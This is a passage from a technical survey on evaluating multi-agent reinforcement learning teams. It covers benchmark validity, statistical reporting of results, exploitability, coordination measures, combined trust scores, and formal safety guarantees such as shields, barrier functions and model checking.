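The table shows how many scenarios had each property. SMAX is a faster reimplementation of the StarCraft battles, and MaBrax consists of simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents. The Multi-Particle Environments (MPE) are small tasks in which simple agents move to landmarks or send messages.

| Tasks | Memory raised returns | Private information flow | Same-moment coupling | Influence over time |
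|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| **All** | **16 of 37 (43%)** | **26 of 37 (70%)** | **24 of 37 (65%)** | **30 of 37 (81%)** |

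Agents' actions depended on their history in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised returns in only 16. MPE was the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria in the table. MPE is also among the simplest suites, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that tests of simple coordination and communication are too small to support strong claims.

The 43% figure depends partly on which scenarios the study included. Agents see the whole state in the five original Overcooked kitchens, so they should not need memory there. Memory helped in 16 of the other 32 scenarios, or half.

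Memory helped on every StarCraft-style map, including the original ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of blind agents, because a network with memory can count time steps, and some of its advantage could come from learning which action to take at each step. In 2025, Tessera and colleagues also trained blind agents on MaBrax without giving them even the time step, and some still earned substantial returns.

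OvercookedV2 was designed to hide information from some of the cooks. The share of scenarios with private information flow rose from 20% in the original Overcooked to 82% in OvercookedV2, which supports the measure. For the StarCraft-style maps, the share was 67% in both versions, so the SMACv2 changes may not have made agents depend more on what their teammates know. This evidence is weak because it covers only three of the newer maps.

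Reacting to observations makes a team more vulnerable to unreliable sensors. In two MPE tasks, Tessera and colleagues added noise to what the agents observed. Returns fell further in the task where actions depended more on current observations. A team that follows a fixed routine can therefore look robust to sensor noise, even though its conventions may fail with a new partner, as the previous section showed.

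All these measures describe policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned, so they do not establish what a task requires of every possible policy. In Hanabi, for example, memory brought no significant gain, but Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the two methods' failure to make good use of it. On one robot task and in several kitchens, the recurrent agents scored well below the memoryless ones, perhaps because they were harder to train. A better algorithm might benefit from memory on these tasks.

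### Do the leading methods lead on other tasks?

A benchmark can also mislead researchers about which training method is best. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 algorithms on tasks with no opposing team. Four of them, EOI, EMC, MASER and CDS, use special methods to encourage agents to explore and had earlier achieved leading results on SMAC, on simulated football or on both. The table shows one task from each of five environments, and higher scores are better. MAA2C is a standard actor-critic method with a central critic.

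| Task | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX | EOI | EMC | MASER | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5 agents | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Warehouse, 4 agents | 1.38 | 4.14 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 4.11 |
| Covering landmarks, 5 agents | −2,313 | −1,910 | −2,531 | −5,817 | −1,962 | −1,940 | −1,642 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 287 | 280 | 0 | 280 | 0 | 0 | 187 |
| Opening doors, 4 agents | −282 | −136 | −211 | −3,051 | −4,518 | −88 | −1,926 |

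EOI, EMC and MASER did worse than the standard methods on most benchmarks, although each did well on some tasks. The exception was CDS, which was among the best methods in the warehouse and landmark tasks. QMIX, which had the highest overall win rate in the original SMAC experiments, failed completely in the warehouse tasks.

The comparison used default settings or those from the original papers, without extensive tuning. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that preliminary tests found no significant differences, but settings can matter greatly, as the experiments on robustness showed. Ten of the 11 algorithms have reported scores for the Overcooked kitchen Coordination Ring, all approximately zero. Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 214 in a kitchen of the same name. The two studies used different code and training settings, so even a score of zero may reflect the set-up more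 than the difficulty of the task.

### Teams of language-model agents

Benchmarks for teams of language models have a similar problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) checked whether they measure four things: task success, the time saved by working in parallel, the quality of collaboration, and the overhead of coordinating. Most reported only task success, and no openly available benchmark covered all four. Zhang selected the 84 works and systems in the audit, 18 of them benchmarks, so it does not show how common these gaps are across the field.

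We cannot tell from task success alone whether a team coordinated or just used more computing. Suppose one agent solves a problem 30% of the time. If five agents try it independently and a checker recognises any correct answer, at least one succeeds 83% of the time without exchanging a message. A fair test would give a single agent the same computing budget and five attempts.

### What a score can support

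Benchmarks are still useful despite these flaws. A difference between two methods' scores is much easier to interpret when both were tested with the same maps, opponent and reward than when each was tested on its own private problem. Shared code and maps also let other researchers find SMAC's weaknesses. Even its easy maps can expose a faulty implementation, which is one reason Samvelyan and colleagues included them.

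A flaw in some maps also doesn't invalidate the others. Blind agents failed on four SMAC maps, so agents still have to respond to events to some extent to succeed there. Samvelyan and colleagues found that memory was crucial in the scenario where three units have to retreat and shoot. But the choice of maps can change how algorithms compare. When Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original results using six of the 14 maps, QMIX's advantage over VDN disappeared.

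A high benchmark score is good evidence that a training method, with particular settings, can produce a team that succeeds on the tested tasks with the tested partners. Supporting a claim about coordination also requires comparing the team with agents that lack the ability in question. For example, if learned traffic lights cut delays by 30% in a simulator and a fixed timetable optimised in the same simulator cuts them by 28%, responding to traffic accounts for at most two percentage points of the improvement. A city would learn more by testing both again with different vehicle arrival times.

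## Which measures should be reported, and how should they be combined?

Traffic lights that cut average delay by 30% might shorten delays somewhat every day, or shorten them greatly on most days and cause gridlock on the rest. A city needs more than one measure of the same test results to distinguish these cases, and a way to reach a decision from those measures.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose the city tests two teams of lights under ten traffic conditions and scores each result from 0 to 100. Team A scores 100 in nine conditions and 0 in the tenth, while team B scores 85 in all ten.

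| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 85 |
| Interquartile mean | 100 | 85 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 30 | 0 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 0 | 85 |
| Average of the worst half | 80 | 85 |

The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Neither measure reflects team A's failure. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), researchers adopted the interquartile mean to compare training algorithms because a few unusual runs affect it less than they affect an ordinary mean. It shows which algorithm usually does better, but it discards the results with gridlock, which the city also wants to know about.

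Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a measure from finance that uses only the worst results:

CVaR_α(X) = E[ X | X ≤ VaR_α(X) ]

X is the score, and VaR_α(X) is the cut-off below which the worst share α of the scores lies. CVaR is the average of that worst share. The choice of α can change whether A or B ranks higher. B leads on the worst 10% and the worst 50%, but A leads by 86 to 85 on the worst 70%. Researchers should fix α before they see the results. A small α also requires a lot of data, since the worst 1% of 100 test episodes is a single episode.

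### Variation between runs and between episodes

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, apply both a measure of spread (the interquartile range) and a measure of risk (CVaR) to each of three sources of variation:

| Source of variation | What the risk measure captures |
|---|---|
| Time, within one training run | Sudden drops, and falls below an earlier peak |
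| Separate training runs | Final scores of the worst runs |
| Episodes of one trained policy | Scores in the worst episodes |

Variation between training runs matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a method will work again. A city that has installed one team of agents with fixed policies will never use the teams from other runs, so it should care more about variation between episodes.

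Chan and colleagues tested five single-agent algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs each. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, but both were relatively unreliable after training. During training, SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure, although their median performance was similar. So neither good performance nor one kind of reliability guaranteed the other kinds of reliability. In a team, an agent's performance also varies with its partners, and the gap between self-play and cross-play scores measures this variation.

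### How many training runs are enough?

Even if two methods are equally good, one will have the higher average by chance, so papers need to report an interval as well as an average. If an experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals should contain the true value. Researchers often calculate the interval with the bootstrap, which involves drawing many new samples from the existing runs, allowing repeats, and recalculating the average for each sample. For scores pooled over several tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends drawing runs separately within each task. It also found that intervals based on three runs are too narrow.

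In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the average interval narrowed from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten runs, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks but 30% on the hardest. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking, found in its tests that bootstrap intervals became trustworthy only with at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment, which would take 20–50 times more computing than usual.

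A few training runs can miss how widely returns vary. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) presents 20 environments in which agents both cooperate and compete, like rival firms in an alliance. When Pant and Yu went from seven training runs to ten, the returns of four algorithms in one environment fell by 59–93%. (Three extra runs can lower an average of positive returns by at most 30%, so these figures presumably compare the new runs with the old ones.) The runs seemed to form two clusters, one at roughly 3,000 and the other between about 42,000 and 117,000. A statistical test supported this for two of the algorithms but not for a third. When returns cluster like this, the mean may not be close to the return of any actual run.

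### A standard protocol, and whether anyone follows it

A third of the 75 papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed gave no measure of uncertainty. Papers also reported very different results for QMIX on the same StarCraft map, even when they used the same version of the game and the same amount of training. About 40% of the papers from 2021 did not test which part of a new method produced the improvement. Gorsane and colleagues proposed these defaults for cooperative teams:

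- Train each method ten times, for 2 million steps if it can reuse old experience and 20 million if it can't.
- Every 10,000 steps, test the current team for 32 episodes and report the mean with a 95% interval.
- Test the best team found during training for 320 episodes.
- Rescale the returns on each task to between 0 and 1, then combine tasks using the interquartile mean, with bootstrap intervals.
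- Publish all settings, code and raw results.

They also want the designers of each environment to fix the set of tasks, so that researchers cannot choose favourable ones afterwards.

The protocol would make papers much easier to compare, but it suits research on algorithms better than decisions about deployment. Its headline figure can leave out failures, as the example of team A showed, though the protocol also includes performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each score. Rescaled scores are not comparable between papers that test different algorithms, because the worst algorithm in each comparison is set to 0 and the best to 1. Suppose two methods earn 80 and 90. If the worst algorithm earns 70, they score 0.5 and 1, but if it earns 0, they score 0.89 and 1.

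Practice had hardly improved by the end of 2022. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022. The share that reported the number of evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63%. About 31% apparently gave no measure of spread, compared with 34% in the earlier papers. These figures are weak evidence about the protocol's influence, because it appeared only in September 2022, when most of those experiments were probably finished. A year later, *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) still described a reproducibility crisis and introduced a training library with standardised reporting built in.

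Papers from 2026 vary widely in how many runs they use and how they report uncertainty. *GARDEN* (2026) uses ten runs and reports standard errors, while *MAGIC* (2026) uses five and reports standard deviations. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (2026) gives 95% intervals from five runs for 57 comparisons but doesn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so about three would look significant by chance if the methods were equally good. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) uses three runs and reports a fault in its code that prevents anyone from reproducing a run exactly. These are only four examples, but they suggest that ten runs is not yet the norm.

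### Exploitability

All the measures so far depend on the opponents or partners that the tester happened to choose. Exploitability concerns the worst possible opponent. It measures how much agents could gain by changing their policies alone, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium. For two players in a zero-sum game, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it as

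exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ max v₁(π₁′, π₂) + max v₂(π₁, π₂′) ]

where v₁ and v₂ are the players' expected rewards, and each maximum runs over all the policies that player could switch to. In matching pennies, suppose the first player shows heads 70% of the time and the second 50%. The first player cannot gain by changing. The second can always show tails, winning 70% of rounds and losing 30%, for an average of 0.4. Exploitability is therefore 0.2.

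Calculating exploitability exactly requires considering every decision point in the game. This is barely feasible for the simpler, limit version of two-player Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit version has about 10¹⁶⁰, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. Timbers and colleagues instead estimated exploitability by freezing one player's policy and training an opponent to beat it. In two small games, the trained opponent found 86% or more of the true exploitability. In a larger poker game, it found nearly all the exploitability of a player that acted at random, but only 69% for one that always called. A trained opponent therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

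Matches between programs can be a poor substitute for measuring how much a program would lose to its worst opponent. In a small poker game, one trained program lost by an average of 0.72 to a program close to equilibrium. Against its worst opponent, it would have lost about 2.39, slightly more than a player that acts at random would lose against its own worst opponent.

Exact figures are becoming available for more games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released exact calculations for five large games and used them to compare over 7,000 training runs. Algorithms designed for imperfect-information games did no better than general policy-gradient methods. For the largest games, head-to-head play remains the standard, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

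Even an exact exploitability figure doesn't fully measure how well agents perform. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also reporting how much training an attacker needs. A cooperative team can have low exploitability and still perform poorly, as when both agents in the earlier two-option game settle on the option with a reward of 5 instead of 10.

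### How a team gets its result

Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, measure four aspects of teamwork alongside return. The exact measure depends on the task:

| Aspect | Choosing tasks on a map | Moving shelves in a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Agents pick the same task | Robots block each other's moves |
| Task completion | Tasks finished per step | Deliveries |
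| Participation | Number of different tasks taken on at once | How evenly robots share the deliveries |
| Efficiency | Agents left idle by a conflict | Steps per delivery |

In the map task, if several agents pick the same job, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a step. Cardei and colleagues made 276 comparisons between pairs of training methods, and in 121 of them the average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those 121, one method left agents idle at least twice as often as the other. (A ratio can exaggerate, since a rise from one conflict in a thousand steps to two is also a doubling.)

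They then trained three algorithms with and without a penalty for agents that lost a conflict, and left the penalty out when scoring both versions. The penalty reduced conflicts by 22.4% for FDQN (a form of deep Q-learning), 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for independent Q-learning, but return changed by less than 0.4% for all three. One reason may be that losing a conflict set an agent back only one step in this task. Real robots that head for the same shelf might collide, so conflicts could matter much more in use than the simulated return suggests.

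These measures can also mislead when reported alone. In one warehouse, MAPPO's robots had only 0.16% of their moves cancelled, compared with 2.27% for IPPO's. But MAPPO's robots rarely got in each other's way because they did hardly any work: they made 0.12 deliveries per episode, while IPPO's made 2.7.

### When the reward decides the ranking

Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms under three rules for sharing reward. Agents received only their own payoff, their own plus a weighted share of the others', or the average of everyone's. Switching from the first rule to the second changed which algorithm performed best in 11 of the 20 environments. In an environment based on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner led the best centrally trained method by 8.1% when agents received only their own payoff. It trailed by 1.7% when they also received a share of the others' payoffs, and by 3.5%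 when they received the average.

The smaller gaps come from seven runs and have no intervals, so they might be due to chance. Returns also appear to be computed from the reward the agents trained on. If so, a new leader may reflect a change in what the agents learned, how they were scored, or both. Cardei and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every team with the same task return.

Differences in reward size between environments can also distort a ranking. For the independent learner ISAC, the environment based on the Apache software project accounts for about 73% of the total return across all 20 environments, so a plain average would mostly compare algorithms on that one environment. Converting results to ranks within each environment prevents this, but then a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

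### Is one trust score defensible?

A city that collects many measures still has to pick one supplier. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) argues that choosing the most trustworthy system from a set requires reducing each system's properties to one number, which should reflect the user's priorities. A single number is also easy to compare and to write into a contract as a threshold. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores for software agents because separate scores are hard to compare across many agents. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) adds intervals to a combined score so that a buyer can see whether a system is clearly above a threshold.

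The main objection to a weighted average is that high scores on some measures can offset a failure on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen with any set of positive weights. For example, if safety has a weight of 20%, a system that scores 0 on safety and 1 on everything else gets 0.8, which beats a system that scores 0.7 on every measure.

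AgentAudit caps the total at 30 out of 100 if security or either of two other critical scores is below 30, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for it. However, a one-point difference can then change the total sharply. If the ten scores had equal weights, a system with 100 in nine of them and 30 in security would get 93, but with 29 in security it would get 30. The weights are also often guesses. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) has 22 uncalibrated weights and advises checking whether the ranking changes under at least three different weightings.

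Li and colleagues found in tests that ordinary performance, robustness and resilience do not always rise and fall together, so combining them into one score can lose information. Two teams with the same total may fail in different circumstances and need different repairs.

Reporting each score separately keeps this information but doesn't determine which system to choose, and each supplier can advertise its best score. The most defensible procedure is to set a minimum for each essential property, then use a single score only to rank the systems that meet every minimum. If the city requires at least 50 in every traffic condition, team A is ruled out despite its higher mean. Setting the minimums still requires judging which failures are tolerable, so the city should publish them, with its reasons, before it sees the results.

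| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return with an interval | Average performance and its uncertainty | Rare failures |
| Interquartile mean | Which method usually does better | Anything in the worst quarter of results |
| Spread between training runs | Methods that depend on a lucky run | How the one installed team varies from day to day |
| Conditional value at risk | Bad outcomes among those tested | Conditions that nobody tested |
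| Exploitability | Weakness against the worst opponent | Poor equilibria, and how hard the weakness is to find |
| Coordination measures | Conflicts, idle agents, uneven work | What those problems would cost in use |
| Robustness and resilience | Losses during a disturbance, and recovery after it | Other types of disturbance |
| Gap between self-play and cross-play | Conventions that strangers do not share | Agents that do badly with everyone |
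| Constraint violations | How often agents exceed a stated limit | Severity, unless recorded, and harms without a limit |
| Single trust score | Overall order under the chosen weights | A failure that other strengths outweigh |

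## What can be guaranteed before deployment?

Tests show how a team of agents behaved in the conditions tried. A formal guarantee is a proof that also covers untried conditions, as long as its assumptions hold. Depending on the method, the proof may show that average harm stays within a limit, that the team never enters an unsafe state, or that noise doesn't change an agent's choice, or it may give the probability of a failure.

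### Constrained training limits an average

Constrained training gives the weakest guarantee about harm. It searches for policies that meet the expected-cost limits of the constrained game described earlier. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced two such methods for teams, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian.

In MACPO, agents update their policies one at a time. Before each update, the method bounds the cost that could result:

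new expected cost ≤ old expected cost + predicted change + ν × D

The predicted change comes from the updating agent's own new policy. D is the total distance that all the agents' policies move in the round, and ν converts that distance into a margin for prediction error. An agent may choose only updates that keep the bound within its limits. Gu and colleagues proved that, under this rule, a team that starts within its limits stays within them after every round, and its expected return never falls.

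D is a sum over agents, so with 100 agents instead of ten, each policy can move only about a tenth as far within the same margin. The margin is also very conservative, because ν is proportional to 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is 39,600 when γ = 0.99. The proof requires measuring the distance in every state, which is infeasible in large problems. The practical version of MACPO averages over sampled states, so it sometimes produces a policy that breaks a limit and needs a corrective step.

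MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises that multiple while the cost is above its limit. It is easier to run than MACPO, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it does not guarantee that hard constraints are met. On simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, both methods brought costs to about zero, even when they started from unsafe policies. HAPPO, which ignores costs, earned at least as much reward as either method on every task.

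Even if the proof applied exactly, it would cover only the average, so a team with rare disasters, like the drones in the earlier example, could still meet the limit. Under an average limit of c, the chance that an episode's cost reaches x can be as high as c/x. For instance, a limit of 0.1 trapped cars per day allows a team of traffic lights to trap 100 cars on one day in 1,000. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a car trapped at step 500 adds only 0.007 to the discounted cost.

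Researchers therefore also report a violation rate, the share of test episodes in which a team breaks a constraint at least once. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses 100 episodes by default. If none of the 100 has a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. The violation rate also counts slight and severe breaches equally.

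Violation rates make the older methods look much worse than their average costs did. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, tested teams of three robots that push a package to a goal without letting it touch an obstacle. The table gives percentages of test episodes, averaged over six training runs:

| Method | One obstacle: no contact | One obstacle: no contact and goal reached | Three obstacles: no contact | Three obstacles: no contact and goal reached |
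|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 10.4 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| MACPO | 9.1 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.4 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 2.2 |
| SafeDiSTL | 82.0 | 35.6 | 17.4 | 3.5 |

With one obstacle, MACPO avoided contact no more often than a method that ignores obstacles. It also never reached the goal, so unsuitable settings may be part of the reason. SafeDiSTL did better by penalizing each robot for a violation in proportion to how strongly its action affected the outcome, which it calculates by differentiating through the simulator. But its advantage nearly disappeared with three obstacles. In a simulated network of seven traffic regions, SafeDiSTL kept the central region below its congestion limit almost all the time and completed 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian controlled congestion about as well but completed only 48% and 42% as many.

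Strict limits are hard to meet in other tasks too. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* sets limits on casualties in StarCraft battles and trains agents mostly in a learned simulator. With equal amounts of real experience, none of the three methods it compares met a limit of zero casualties. Its own method met 5 of 12 looser limits. When training weighted casualties five times as heavily as reward, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

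Theory can also bound the violations that accumulate during training. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound on total violation that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes make the bound ten times as large. The bound applies to the team's average cost, so it can hold even when one agent has most of the collisions.

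### Shields rule out unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks actions before the agents carry them out and replaces any that could lead to harm. To build one, an engineer models which states can follow each joint action and marks the unsafe states. A computer removes those, then repeatedly removes every state from which no joint action is certain to lead to a remaining state. For example, it removes the state in which a car is five metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, because the car cannot stop in time. The shield then allows only actions that lead to the remaining states. It does this whatever the agents' policy, so the guarantee also covers training, when agents explore at random.

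*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly et al., 2021) compares one central shield with several regional ones. The central shield checks the agents' joint action and, if it is unsafe, changes as few agents' actions as possible. If one robot stays put and another tries to move into its square, the shield makes only the second robot wait. Each regional shield covers one block of the map, and a robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it.

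In evaluation on four grid maps with two agents, one learning method averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions without a shield and none with either kind of shield. Raising the penalty for collisions was a poor substitute, because on two maps it led independent learners to stop pursuing their targets.

The computation needed to build a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on these maps. Regional shields worked with four agents in a different task, with no collisions in 20,000 training episodes, compared with 14,419 without a shield. However, on one map the average reward was 38 with regional shields and 74 with a central one. The researchers also had to design the regions by hand, and building a shield for a crowded region would run into the same exponential growth.

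A separate shield for each agent would avoid coordination at run time, but sometimes no such shield exists. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives the example of ten cars driving in a line. A car in the middle cannot guarantee its own safety, because it cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and a damaged car can no longer control its distance to the car in front. The paper therefore lets each car's proof assume that the car behind will not hit it. The rearmost car needs no such assumption, so the proofs can start there and work forwards. Each car then needs only a small shield based on its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. In the two case studies, this cut computing time from hours to seconds.

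The proofs form a chain in this example, but agents may also depend on each other in a circle. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. The agents could be two robots at a narrow doorway, with 1 meaning "enter". If each robot's shield must guarantee safety whatever the other robot does, neither can ever enter, but if robot 2 is obliged to wait, robot 1 can go through.

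A set of such obligations, one per agent, is a contract. The method checks the whole contract at once and proves that the team stays safe if every agent takes only the actions its shield allows. In three of the six test environments, no shields could guarantee the chosen safety rules regardless of what teammates did, but contracts could. Finding a contract requires a search, which considered up to 12,001 candidates and certified up to 390. The learning curves show only reward because the proof already rules out safety violations within the model.

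Agents that observe only part of their environment can also use shields. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports zero collisions with its better shield and little or no loss in task performance.

### Barrier functions keep a system inside a safe set

Control barrier functions do a similar job for systems that move continuously, such as drones. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Every action must then satisfy

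h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

where α is between 0 and 1. In continuous time, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh. If h starts at zero or above and the condition always holds, h can never become negative.

Suppose two drones must stay at least 2 metres apart, so h is their distance in metres minus 2, and α is 0.1. When they are 5 metres apart, h is 3 and may fall by at most 0.3 in the next step, so they can move at most 30 centimetres closer. At 2.1 metres, they can move only 1 centimetre closer. A filter usually picks the permitted action closest to the one the learned policy chose.

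The guarantee also requires that a permitted action always exists. Two fast drones may not be able to slow down enough, so h usually has to depend on speed as well as distance. Engineers call a filter "recursively feasible" if each permitted action leaves another available at the next step. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) applies barrier functions of this kind to learned driving policies.

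Designing h by hand is difficult for large teams, so researchers also train neural networks to represent it. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, use a network whose only input is what is near each agent. They prove that one such function can keep a team of any size safe, so engineers can train it on a small team and use it on a larger one. In their tests, real drones swapped positions and docked on a moving target without colliding. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses symmetry to improve scaling further, since rotating a scene should not change whether it is safe.

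The proof applies only if the trained network satisfies the barrier condition in every relevant state, and good results on sampled states do not establish that. Brorholt and colleagues make a similar objection to a related method that rewards policies for meeting such a condition, because encouraging safety does not guarantee it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that strong guarantees tend to need detailed knowledge of the system and produce cautious behaviour, while learned barrier functions scale more easily but guarantee less.

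### Voting protects a decision from small errors

Randomised smoothing protects an agent's decision from errors in its observations. The agent adds random noise to many copies of its observation, runs its policy on each copy, and takes the action that the policy outputs most often.

To see why this gives a bound, suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share p of noisy copies, more than half, leads to the same action. An attacker who shifts the observation by a distance δ shifts the whole cloud of copies with it. At worst, the action's share falls to

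Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The action keeps its majority as long as δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). If σ is two cars and p is 90%, the vote withstands any shift of up to 2.6 cars. If p is 99%, it withstands 4.7. The distance combines the errors in all inputs, so being wrong by half a car on each of 64 detectors already amounts to a shift of 4. More noise can protect against larger errors, but it also hides real information from the agent.

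*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates a bound for every agent and takes the smallest as the team's bound. Adding an agent can therefore lower the team's bound but never raise it. Each agent also has to estimate p from a sample, so its bound could be wrong. If 100 agents each have a bound with 99.9% confidence, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is about 10%.

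These bounds apply to one decision at a time, whereas an attacker can choose each error based on the effects of earlier ones. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a bound on total reward against such an attacker, but only for a single agent. Smoothing also doesn't make an action safe, because the vote may preserve the original policy's choice even when it would cause a collision.

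An agent can use a similar vote to guard against false messages. Suppose it receives nine messages, of which at most two are false, and runs its policy on every pair, counting each resulting action as a vote. At most 15 of the 36 pairs contain a false message, so any action with 16 or more votes must have at least one vote from a pair of honest messages. If the agent acts only when an action reaches 16 votes, attackers cannot make it take an action that no honest pair supports. However, each vote uses only two of the nine messages, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of messages.

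### Model checking calculates the probability of failure

Model checking works out the probability that a system meets a stated requirement. For a team with fixed policies, the probability of staying safe for k more steps follows a recursion much like the one for the value function:

P(s, k) = Σ_{s′} p_π(s′ | s) × P(s′, k − 1)

where p_π gives the transition probabilities under the team's policies. P is 0 in unsafe states and P(s, 0) is 1 in safe ones. Unlike a simulation, the calculation includes every possible sequence of events in the model, however rare.

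If the policies are not fixed, a model checker can calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of staying safe that any policy could produce, as *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If the lowest probability is 99.9%, every policy is at least that safe, including ones the agents have yet to learn. The highest probability shows only how safe the safest policy would be.

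When agents have different goals, the calculation needs an assumption about how they will behave. In *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018) assume that the players follow a Nash equilibrium with the highest combined payoff. They added this method to the PRISM-games tool and applied it to network protocols and robot navigation. An overview by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, adds correlated equilibria and a fairness criterion. But learned agents often do not play an equilibrium, as the attacks on KataGo showed, so these results may not describe a trained team.

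*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) checks trained policies in games where agents take turns. This scales better than checking the whole game at once, but the size of the model remains the main obstacle. Ten robots on a floor of 100 squares have up to 10²⁰ combinations of positions, far too many to list. Engineers therefore have to simplify the model, and the result applies to the real team only if the simplified model keeps everything relevant to safety.

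### What if the assumptions are wrong?

A shield's model does not have to be complete. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that a rough map from satellite images might be enough to shield a team of rescue robots. Brorholt and colleagues' method needs a model of only the possible outcomes of each action, not their probabilities, but the model must include every outcome that can occur. For example, their model assumes that cars can slow by two metres per second every second, so the proof no longer applies if ice halves that rate.

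*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives a strict guarantee for a single agent when the dynamics relevant to safety are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they seldom are, so it estimates a range for each transition probability from data and builds a shield for the worst case within those ranges. Its guarantee, also for a single agent, holds with high confidence rather than certainty. For games with several agents, *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) extends model checking to uncertain models.

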